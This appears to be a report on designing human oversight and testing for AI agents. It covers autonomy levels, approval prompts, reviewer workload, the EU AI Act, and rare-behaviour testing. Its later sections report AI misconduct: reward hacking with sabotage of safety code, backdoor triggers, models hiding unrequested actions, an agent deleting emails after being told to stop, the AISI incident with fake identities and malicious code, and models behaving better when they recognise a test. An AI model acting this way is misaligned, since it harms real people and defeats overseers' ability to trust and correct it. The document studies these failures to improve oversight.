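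For routine actions, a rough calculation can show whether a check is worth its cost. Suppose a check takes three minutes and costs £1.50 in staff time. If one meeting change in 100 is wrong and each mistake costs £10, an unchecked change costs 10p on average, so checking wastes money. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong and each mistake costs £5,000, an unchecked payment costs £5 on average, so checking pays for itself if the reviewer catches at least 30 per cent of the wrong payments. This reasoning does not work for catastrophic losses, because the probabilities are mostly guesses and an organisation may not survive even one such loss. It is safer to withhold permission for actions that could cause them.

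### From operator to observer

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's internal agents by risk, traces the practice to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea vehicles. For AI agents it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the user's role. They illustrate all five with the same model, the same tools and the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

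- Operator: the user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search terms, or summarises a report when the user asks.
- Collaborator: the user and the agent agree a plan and divide the work. The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expert advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
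- Approver: the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or when it reaches an action that needs consent, such as using a password.
- Observer: the agent delivers a finished report. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency stop, and has no other control.

Consultants and approvers are easy to confuse because both answer questions. In the example, the agent asks a consultant what the report should achieve, but it picks a format itself before asking an approver to confirm it. An approver can reject a poor option but may never learn of a better one.

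Most useful agents will work at several levels of autonomy at once. The user of the office agent is an observer of its summaries and an approver of its price quotes, so assigning one level to the whole agent would hide an important difference. A low level can also make an agent seem safer than it is. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that earns money by itself with one that needs a user to click first. If users click readily, the two agents carry similar risks.

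Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's autonomy level by first running it on a set of tasks without help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a person starts giving approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent passes. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs to do the job, which may be less than it needs to do the job safely. An agent that completes every task but damages other people's files along the way would be rated fully autonomous unless the testers count the damage as failure.

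### Relaxing approvals as the record grows

Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with many approval requirements, and the organisation relaxes them as the agent proves reliable, so nobody has to guess the right level at the start. This is better than leaving users to turn approvals off as they gain experience, as many of Anthropic's users did, with no set standard for the agent to meet. The organisation sets the standard in advance, such as 500 correct invoices in a row, and names the person who decides whether the agent has met it. That person also needs the authority to restore the approvals. The AI companies' published plans do not name anyone who holds this authority.

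A good record on familiar tasks is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Suppose an agent has processed 1,000 invoices without a serious error. If errors are independent and equally likely each time, the true rate of serious errors is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time (the limit *p* solves (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup> = 0.05). If only 20 of those invoices were in a foreign currency, the same calculation gives a limit of 14 per cent for that group. The record gives no limit for credit notes, which the agent has never handled.

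A change of setting can have the same effect as a change of task. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's office. Claude lost money at first, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Some months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, it did much better. The same system then did nominally the same job for different customers at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This was not a controlled comparison, but a company that had granted the system autonomy based on its later results in the first office would have misjudged how it would perform in the second.

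While a person approves every action, the agent's record reflects the person's judgment as well as the agent's. Mistakes the person corrects may never appear in it, and mistakes the person approves may be counted as successes. A better test is to have someone decide a sample of cases without seeing the agent's proposals, then compare their decisions with the proposals.

An organisation should therefore relax approval requirements for one type of action at a time, and only in the setting where the agent built its track record. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates with a similar rule. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The certificate would lapse if the developer changed the model or the tools, or moved the agent to a new environment, though a minor change could get a quicker review. The agent also has to recognise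 unfamiliar cases and go back to asking for approval, which is hard because systems are often poor at detecting the limits of their own competence.

### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers think AI systems should not be given the highest level of autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the more control people give up, the greater the risks to them. They reviewed products and research against a list of values such as privacy, safety and accuracy, and found no clear benefit from full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

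Their scale measures how much the model controls what the program does, rather than the user's role. At the bottom, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths, selects tools, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code. Below the top level, the developers determine what code the agent can use, so they can block, for example, all communication with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could create a way to communicate that they had not thought of.

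Mitchell and colleagues support their case with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The incident is a strong argument for keeping people in charge of launching nuclear weapons, because the consequences would be extremely severe and irreversible, but it is much less relevant to an agent that reschedules meetings.

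Supporters of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of what people can, reply that it would help with problems such as climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains. Some think it would be fully autonomous by nature. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over AGI if anyone builds it. The benefits its supporters describe do not obviously require giving up that control.

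Feng and colleagues offer a narrower defence of agents that act without user involvement. They accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they see two exceptions. The first is when the material is so complex that users would introduce errors the agent would have avoided. The second is when the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its mistakes cannot affect the outside world. A developer would have to show that the first exception applies to each task, and it justifies only ignoring the user's corrections. It does not justify removing the stop button, which Feng and colleagues keep even at their highest level of autonomy.

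The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they define full autonomy differently. An agent that runs unattended for a month with one fixed tool is at the top of Feng's scale but well below the top of Mitchell's. A programming agent that writes and runs code but consults its user throughout is at the top by Mitchell's table of levels and well below it on Feng's scale. Such agents are now ordinary products, so if the table defines full autonomy, Mitchell's proposal has already failed. But the paper's text defines it more strictly, as writing and running code *beyond predefined constraints*. Under that definition, a programming agent in a closed environment is acceptable, provided that its code can't change the environment's boundaries. Designers can adopt that condition without settling the larger argument.

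### Three layers of oversight

Once the team has decided which actions people will approve or watch, it has to define those people's jobs. Gaube and colleagues separate the task layer, where the work gets done, from the oversight layer, where people look for risks in that work and intervene. Each layer has its own goals, staff, technology and organisational rules. The distinction is useful because one person often works in both. A radiologist who reads a scan with an AI tool is doing the task, but becomes the tool's overseer when they reject its output.

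The oversight layer usually has to cover three kinds of work. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system, its users' training or how they work. Compliance oversight checks that everyone meets their legal and contractual duties, and enforces those duties. In all three, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide whether to intervene, and do so if necessary. They then monitor the effects, which starts the cycle again.

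Gaube and colleagues work through the example of an AI tool for head CT scans that marks suspected bleeding, gives a probability and moves urgent-looking scans up the radiologist's list. Such tools are known to have trouble when the scanner changes, so suppose a hospital installs a new scanner and the tool begins to miss small bleeds in its images.

The radiologist on duty oversees the tool in real time. They compare its output with the image, earlier scans and the patient's history, and see a bleed that the tool has not marked. They override the tool, write the correct report and alert the neurosurgeons. This protects the patient, but the help may come late because the tool had left the scan low on the list.

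Senior radiologists, the hospital's safety team and the tool's designers are responsible for systemic oversight. They review combined figures every week or month, and sooner after an incident or a software update. They look at how often the tool raises an alert, where radiologists disagree with it and whether it does worse for some groups of patients. In this case, they find that the disagreements cluster around the new scanner. They can stop using the tool on that scanner, ask the supplier to retrain it, or suspend it altogether.

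Compliance officers and regulators then check whether the hospital used the tool for its approved purpose and reported the harm. They work from audits, incident reports and patients' claims, and apply formal rules rather than the clinical judgement the radiologist relies on. They can order retraining, restrict the tool's use or withdraw its certification.

The later stages depend on the radiologist recording the disagreement after the first correction. If they only fix the report, the safety team has nothing to count. One radiologist might see the tool miss two bleeds in a month and put that down to chance, while it keeps missing bleeds on other people's shifts. Recording therefore has to take very little effort or happen automatically.

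Gaube and colleagues also give questions for finding weak points. For monitoring, they ask whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether the overseer is able to act and whether a suitable action is available. For example, the clerk who approves the office agent's payments might have to go to the third screen to see that a supplier has just changed its bank details. The information is available, but the clerk is unlikely to notice it.

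The evidence for the framework is still thin. Its developers turned it into a template and completed the template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and diagnosis. In the hiring case, completing it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. But nobody measured whether the template reduced harm, and none of the four cases involved an open-ended agent. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need limits set before release.

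### Choosing the overseer

The four conditions of Sterz and colleagues (power to act, understanding, self-control and fitting intentions) can be used to specify an overseer's job. How much of each an overseer needs depends on the setting. A person working beside a factory robot needs a stop button. Someone overseeing a tool that scores university applications may only need to be able to disregard the score and report the problem to the supplier.

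Overseers need real power to affect outcomes. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as objections that an organisation ignores by default. Time pressure can remove both power and understanding. If a warning appears two seconds before a payment goes out, the clerk has no time to work out what is wrong or stop the payment. Overseers' self-control suffers when almost nothing happens, because their minds wander.

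Organisations can easily undermine an overseer's intentions without meaning to. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and must also correct unfairness in the tool that ranks them. If the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people with lower scores, the two duties conflict. Requiring overseers to justify their decisions can make them more careful, but an overseer who has to file a report after every override, and none after an acceptance, has a reason to accept. Also requiring reasons for a sample of acceptances would make the burden more even.

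According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An organisation that appoints an overseer without power or understanding therefore has someone to blame but no protection. In related work, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that among people overseeing a drone that crashed, those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those with one. This finding is about how people felt, not how well they did the job. The four conditions rest more on argument than experiment, but it is hard to think of an effective overseer who lacks any of them.

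### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act turns some of these conditions into legal duties. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
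- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The list covers power and understanding well, but it addresses self-control only in the point about automation bias and omits intentions. Article 26 also requires organisations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

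These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). The rules for high-risk AI built into products apply from 2 August 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

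Many agents will remain outside Article 14 even then. A system counts as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls into one of eight listed areas. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many agents fit neither description. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that books meetings and pays invoices probably would not, even with access to all the company's money. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. An organisation that waits for a legal requirement before assigning overseers may therefore leave some agents without one.

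### How much one person can review

Each approval requirement takes reviewers' time, and a design team can work out how much before the agent starts. If the office agent takes 2,000 actions a day and refers 5 per cent of them to a person, there will be 100 referrals a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes five hours.

One full-time employee can manage that, but only if review is most of the job. If it goes to a manager who already has a full day's work, the checks will be late or careless. Long runs of similar approvals also wear down attention, even in someone who has the time.

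The average also leaves out how long referrals wait. If they arrive at random over an eight-hour day and the reviewer does nothing else, the long-run average wait is about two and a half minutes. If a new type of task raises the share of referrals from 5 to 7.5 per cent, the work grows by half, to seven and a half hours, which still fits into the day. But the average wait grows ninefold, to more than 22 minutes, because the reviewer has little spare time to catch up after a busy spell. At 8 per cent there is no spare time, and the backlog tends to grow from day to day. Waits also grow if the agent takes on more tasks and refers the same share of them.

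More reviewers would shorten the queue, but they would not see the 1,900 actions that the agent does not refer. Suppose ten of the day's 2,000 actions are harmful, the agent refers eight of them and the reviewer catches six. Four get through, including two that no reviewer saw. Checking 20 randomly chosen unreferred actions each day would take another hour. It would rarely catch either of those two the same day, but over several weeks it would show whether the rule for referring actions misses a particular kind of mistake.

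If the reviews take more time than the reviewer has, the organisation can hire another reviewer, make each action easier to check, or stop referring actions that are easy to undo. It can also slow the agent down until its overseers can keep up, as Carlucci and colleagues require in their hazard analysis. Cutting the time per review from three minutes to one would reduce the total to 100 minutes, but the reviewer would probably catch fewer mistakes.

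## Testing for behaviour nobody specified

Most software tests start from a requirement. If the office agent may pay suppliers no more than £2,000 a day, a tester can try to push it over the limit and record a pass or a fail. A tester can't write a test like this for emergent behaviour, because nobody has thought of the behaviour yet. The tester has to invent situations, watch everything the agent does in them, and decide afterwards whether any of it is a problem.

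ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated road vehicles, sorts situations by whether they are safe and whether the engineers know about them (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026, *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*). In verification, testers examine known unsafe situations to find the boundary at which the system begins to fail. In validation, they use simulations and randomised scenarios to search for unsafe situations that nobody has identified.

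Passing a verification test shows that the system met a requirement under the conditions of the test. Finding nothing in validation is harder to interpret, because there may be nothing to find or the testers may have looked in the wrong places. Hazard analysis methods such as STPA can guide the search, but STPA produces many scenarios, and Hodge and colleagues note that only a few are edge cases, the rare situations at the limits of what a system was designed for. In their tool, one language model writes layouts of obstacles and goals for a self-navigating machine, a second model criticises them, and a simulator runs them. Like every open-ended search, the tool then has to divide its effort between varying layouts that caused trouble and trying quite different ones.

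### Auditing a model with other models

An office full of people is harder to simulate than an obstacle course. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses language models to do it. A person writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to explore. One seed might ask whether an agent that has paid the wrong supplier will hide the mistake from its manager. Anthropic describes a loop that then runs without human help:

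1. An auditor model turns the seed into a scenario. It writes the standing instructions for the model under test, plays the user and invents tools, such as a payments screen.
2. The model under test responds. When it uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result, so no money moves.
3. The auditor adapts to what it sees. It can send another message, or roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different approach.
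4. A third model, the judge, scores the finished transcript on a list of traits, such as deceiving the user or taking drastic action that nobody requested.

The third step makes the audit open-ended because the auditor can follow up an odd reply, whereas a fixed test continues the same way whatever the model does. The fourth step is less open-ended because the judge scores traits that somebody has listed.

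Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compares models from several companies, though newer models have since replaced them. Each model faced 181 seeds with each of two auditors, producing 362 transcripts, and three judges from three companies scored every transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. The scores showed that Grok 4 deceived users more than the others did. When Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts, they found a recurring pattern in which the model took an action nobody had asked for, then misrepresented it when questioned.

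People also choose the situations. Anthropic reports that most of the work on seeds is thinking up behaviours and scenarios, partly from real incidents. Researchers then try draft seeds on a few models, read the transcripts to see whether the auditor behaved plausibly, and rewrite the seeds where it did not. They also decide whether a surprising action is a fault. The scores cannot be used to estimate how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, because they depend on how many seeds test for each kind of misbehaviour, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary.

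Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. With version 3.0, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to make the tool independent of any AI company. The auditor and judge models can still share the blind spots of the model they examine. Mixing models from different companies reduces that risk by an unknown amount.

### Training on one task can change behaviour in others

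Testing a model only on the job it was trained for can miss harmful behaviour elsewhere, as Betley and colleagues (2025) showed in *Emergent Misalignment*. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. Some said that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the further-trained model's rate was about 6 per cent, so the 20 per cent figure partly reflects the choice of questions.

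Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough, and the effect seems to depend on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

A test confined to coding would have found that the model wrote insecure code, like the code in its training examples, but would have missed the answers about enslaving people. In a further experiment, Betley and colleagues included flawed code only in examples that contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1 per cent of the time when it was absent. Even a broad set of questions would probably have missed the problem unless the testers knew the phrase.

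Training on data other than code can also produce the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to ordinary practice, which partly meets the objection that no company would deliberately train a model on such material. The researchers gave a model information about reward hacking, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models. The model learned to hack its rewards, and other misbehaviour appeared at the same time. When given work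 on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of runs. Standard safety training on chat conversations then made it behave well in chat tests, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent. The setup was still partly artificial, since the researchers had supplied the information about hacking. For a company that deploys agents, the most useful finding is that good behaviour in chat tests is weak evidence of good behaviour on long tasks with tools.

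### What a clean set of tests can rule out

The limit of 0.3 per cent for an agent with 1,000 clean invoices follows from a general rule. If testers see no instance of a behaviour in *n* independent runs, the upper limit *p* on its rate, at 95 per cent confidence, solves (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so the limit is about −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 3/*n*.

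| Runs without the behaviour | Highest rate still plausible | Occurrences in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 per cent | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 per cent | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 per cent | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001 per cent | 10 |

If a behaviour occurs on average once in 100,000 runs, 1,000 test runs have a 99 per cent chance of missing it, because 0.99999<sup>1000</sup> is about 0.99. Yet it would occur on average ten times in a million uses, a total that a popular agent may reach very quickly. A tester would need about 300,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

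Real tests give weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because the runs are rarely independent. If a behaviour appears in none of the 362 transcripts from a Petri audit, the formula gives a limit of 0.8 per cent. But the transcripts come from 181 seeds, each run by two auditors. If both auditors always got the same result from a seed, there would be only 181 independent runs and the limit would be 1.7 per cent. Both limits apply only to situations that resemble the seeds.

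Testers are much more likely to find a rare fault if they concentrate on the situations where it occurs. Suppose the office agent mishandles one in ten credit notes in foreign currencies, and such notes make up one task in 10,000. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, so a test of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks would almost certainly miss the fault. Thirty tests of only foreign credit notes would have a 96 per cent chance of catching it (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>), but somebody must first think of testing those notes.

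This example is a simple form of importance sampling, in which testers make a rare event more common and then adjust their estimate to correct for that. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried a more general version in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They searched for inputs that made a chosen output more likely and gave those inputs less weight in the final estimate. This worked better than random sampling, but they tested it only on very small models, with inputs drawn from precisely defined distributions, unlike the inputs a deployed agent receives from its users.

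*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from ordinary tests. The researchers estimate the probability that each prompt will produce the bad behaviour, rather than only recording whether it did. That probability may be minute but is seldom zero. The highest probability in a batch rises with the number of prompts and, after a suitable transformation, plots as roughly a straight line against the logarithm of that number. The researchers fit the line to a small batch and extend it, much as hydrologists estimate a once-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. Their forecasts held up for query volumes up to 1,000 times larger than those they tested.

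The method assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts, and that the same pattern governs both common and extreme cases. A trigger phrase like the one Betley and colleagues used would break the second assumption, because responses to ordinary prompts would not show what the phrase does. Extrapolation is therefore more useful for estimating how often a known kind of misbehaviour will occur than for finding a new one.

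### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

Tests of a capable agent can cause harm if the agent can reach the outside world. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks in which agents had to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run.

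In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project, using fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. The designers had treated the runs as separate, but the internet connected them. A diagram of the test would have shown this hazard only if it included an arrow between runs.

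Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21 per cent) and 1 of 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs per model, too few to rule out rates below 28 per cent.

AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the agent's persistence with a hard task and partly to its own choices in designing the test:

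- It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not review that decision quickly enough as models improved.
- It switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, in order to measure the models' full ability.
- It did not tell the agents to avoid using the open internet against others or deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed necessary.
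- In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This cannot be the whole explanation, since agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed.
- Nobody had built monitoring to watch this evaluation as it ran.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert had stopped every run and isolated the machines. People outside AISI had already limited the damage. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who found it suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that in several cases human vigilance narrowly prevented worse damage, and that there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop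 a more capable agent.

AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building finer network controls. It is also introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions during a run, along with checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It has begun to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. In a later statement, AISI (2026) says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

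AISI asks readers to interpret the incident with caution. It saw a small number of events under very specific conditions, which its own choices helped to create, and it cannot tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The models are not sold to the public in the configurations it tested. AISI found no real-world harm from the incident, and the agents did not break out of the closed environment, since they used access that AISI had given them. It could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real. It still considers the incident, along with others that OpenAI and Anthropic reported at about the same time, a sign of where agents are heading.

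### Why earlier tests gave no warning

Anthropic had four similar incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises because a mistake had left the exercises connected to the internet. Anthropic admits that its auditing before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. In its release documents for Mythos 5, it had judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8.

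The reason was that Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When it built one after the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. Another 100,000 runs of the existing tests might never have exposed this behaviour in Mythos 5, but two runs of the new exercise would have had a 96 per cent chance of doing so.

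In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better evidence would have stopped the agent. An agent on a long task periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools. They also asked it directly whether an attack would be harmful and out of scope.

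With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm real people. With 16, it still continued the attack in every observed run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction may have been weaker because it came from a summary, when it would normally come from the developer or user. Six of the seven models in the experiment, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

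A questionnaire about right and wrong is therefore a poor substitute for watching an agent work. The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide either, since only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

### When a model recognises a test

Järviniemi and colleagues left an eighth model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the result. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". It undermines every test described so far, because a model that knows it is being tested may not behave as it would in use.

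Evaluation awareness has become more common in Anthropic's recent models. In the company's automated audits, researchers use tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether the model treats the situation as a test and lets that affect a real choice. They found this in 43 per cent of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compiles these figures and objects that Anthropic reports almost nothing about whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

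A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used one rather obvious trap. Fable 5.2 did cheat on another task with a flawed scoring system.

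A model that recognises tests can look safer than it is, and a successor that recognises more of them can look like an improvement. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real and in 2 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half its tests, the testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 6 per cent. If its successor has the same tendencies but recognises nine tests in ten, they will measure 2.8 per cent. In Järviniemi and colleagues' data, Opus 5.5 did not attack at all, and they think this may partly be because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

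Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might have held back in a real network. But during the original incident, Mythos 5 had also stated that its environment was simulated, and it was wrong.

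More realistic tests help to some extent. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic's researchers rewrote the seeds by hand and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced Claude models' expressed awareness of being tested by a median of 47 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the seeds alone and 37 per cent for the filter alone. However, some models overlooked temptations that had become less conspicuous, so the audit no longer tested how they would respond to them. Anthropic later added an option to run audits inside the software that surrounds a model in real use. None of this measures awareness that a model does not express, and the researchers had no firm evidence that greater realism reduced it.

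Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model writes that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour under the same conditions deserves much less weight, since the model may have behaved well only because it detected the test.

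## Asking a person before the system acts

Tests cannot reveal everything an agent will do, so many designs have a person check some actions before they take effect. An approval prompt is an agent's request for a person's permission to take one action. Suppose the office agent tries to pay a supplier £1,840. It sends the payment instruction to the software around the model, which checks it against a set of rules and finds that it needs consent. The software holds the instruction and shows the request to a clerk. If the clerk allows it, the software makes the payment and reports the result to the agent. If the clerk refuses, the software tells the agent, which either looks for another way to finish the task or stops.

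The software must block the action until a person approves it, because a model may not follow an instruction to ask first. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. The software must also carry out exactly what the person approved. For example, an agent should not be able to change the amount of a payment after a clerk has approved it.

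### Every action, risky actions, plans or batches

Designers can have the system ask a person to approve single actions or larger pieces of work. The table compares four arrangements for an office agent that takes 2,000 actions a day.

| What the person approves | Cost to the person | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 2,000 prompts, or 100 hours a day at three minutes each | A harmful action among hundreds of routine ones |
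| Only risky actions | A few prompts, if the rule for choosing them is good | Risky actions that the rule treats as safe |
| A whole plan | One longer decision before work starts | Steps that the agent adds or changes later |
| A batch, such as the day's refunds | One sitting, at a convenient time | One bad item in a long list |

Reviewing requests in a batch delays urgent ones, but it can reveal patterns that a person could miss when prompted about each request separately, such as ten refunds to the same account. Designers can also combine plans and single prompts by adding checkpoints within a task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints along the way to one confirmation at the end.

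If people approve only risky actions, someone or something has to decide which actions are risky. Yan compared three approaches in a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The first group approved or refused every action. The second group reviewed only the ten actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

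The first group blocked 60 per cent of the overreach, the second 54 per cent and the third about 40 per cent. People in the third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly postponed the decision, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. In the second group, the model flagged every case of overreach and people still approved 46 per cent of them, which suggests that filter designers can't rely on flagging alone.

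Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task did not call for it, even if the participant welcomed it. In the first group, 88 per cent approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would want. Excluding that call, the first group approved 32 per cent of the overreach and the second 40 per cent. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. No participant's real money or messages were at risk.

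### What the approver needs to see

Many approval prompts give the person little information for judging the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and some ask only whether to allow "this action". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports about agents working on files and identifies uninformative prompts as a factor in 31. For example, a request to run a script may show the script's name but not what the script will do.

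Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that a prompt make clear what an action's consequences are and whether anyone can reverse it, and that it distinguish what the agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. For the £1,840 payment, the clerk should see the payee, the amount, the matching order, and how long the bank can still recall the money. If the supplier's bank details changed yesterday, the prompt should show that first.

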